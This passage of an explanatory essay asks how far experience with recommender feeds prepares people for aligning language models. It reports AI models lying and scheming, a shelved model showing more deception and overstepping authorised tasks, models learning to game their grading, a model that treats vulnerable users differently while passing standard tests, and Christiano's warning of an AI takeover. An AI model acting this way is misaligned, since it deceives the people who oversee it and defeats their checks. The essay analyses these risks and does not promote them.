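Shah's view of current language models makes them seem more like recommenders than his 2021 argument did. He told Wiblin that companies were running reinforcement learning over periods of a week at most, so he expected models to learn to pursue short-term reward rather than form ambitious long-term goals. He also said that most reported cases of lying and scheming didn't resemble a competent AI pursuing such a goal. If he was right, the most common failures of language models at the end of 2025 resembled clickbait, because both came from pursuing short-term reward. This similarity doesn't make feeds a good analogy for the systems he worries about, and models have become much more capable since he spoke.

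Work on feeds offers little preparation for some problems described in 2026. The Wall Street Journal, according to Reuters, reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks in the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A feed can spread other people's lies, but it makes no statements of its own, and engineers have no reason to ask it what it did. It also has no tasks to exceed, whereas an agent with access to files, accounts and other software can do things that nobody requested. Years of work on ranking would have taught engineers almost nothing about setting limits for such an agent.

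Experience with feeds is somewhat more useful for thinking about alignment training that fails outside the situations it covered. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that such training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed it only in narrow contexts. Facebook had a simple version of this problem when its software failed to recognise posts about civic matters in some countries, so the protections for those posts didn't apply. Engineers can learn from this to test a safeguard wherever they use it, but it doesn't help them predict how a model with one set of learned habits will act in thousands of kinds of task.

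Methods of oversight also carry over poorly. In an October 2026 review, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. METR thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. Feeds are also safe to adjust because their abilities are limited, so years of adjusting them are weak evidence of how well people could correct a system without those limits.

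Feeds offer more lessons than single chatbots do about a current concern, which is what happens when many AI agents respond to one another. Trivedi and colleagues imagine rival booking agents that reserve restaurant tables they may not need, while the restaurants' own software responds by overbooking. Every system works as intended, yet some tables stay empty in fully booked restaurants. Publishers and creators have been adapting to rankings in a similar way for more than a decade, and platforms have records of how they did it that could help researchers study interactions among AI agents.

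Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI on human feedback, has given the current warning that most resembles the one about feeds. He said in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'*. He is concerned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for really helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. The first concern is close to the one *Human Compatible* raises about feeds, with scores in place of clicks.

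Feeds support Christiano's premise that optimising a score can lead away from what people want, but they provide no evidence about whether a capable system would go on to seize control, or how soon. When a ranking rewarded clickbait, publishers did most of the gaming, and anyone could see the headlines. Williams and colleagues' model was harder to catch, because it treated vulnerable users differently and still did well on standard tests, but it had no plan to escape correction. Christiano is worried about systems that may understand how people grade them and be able to hide what they are doing.
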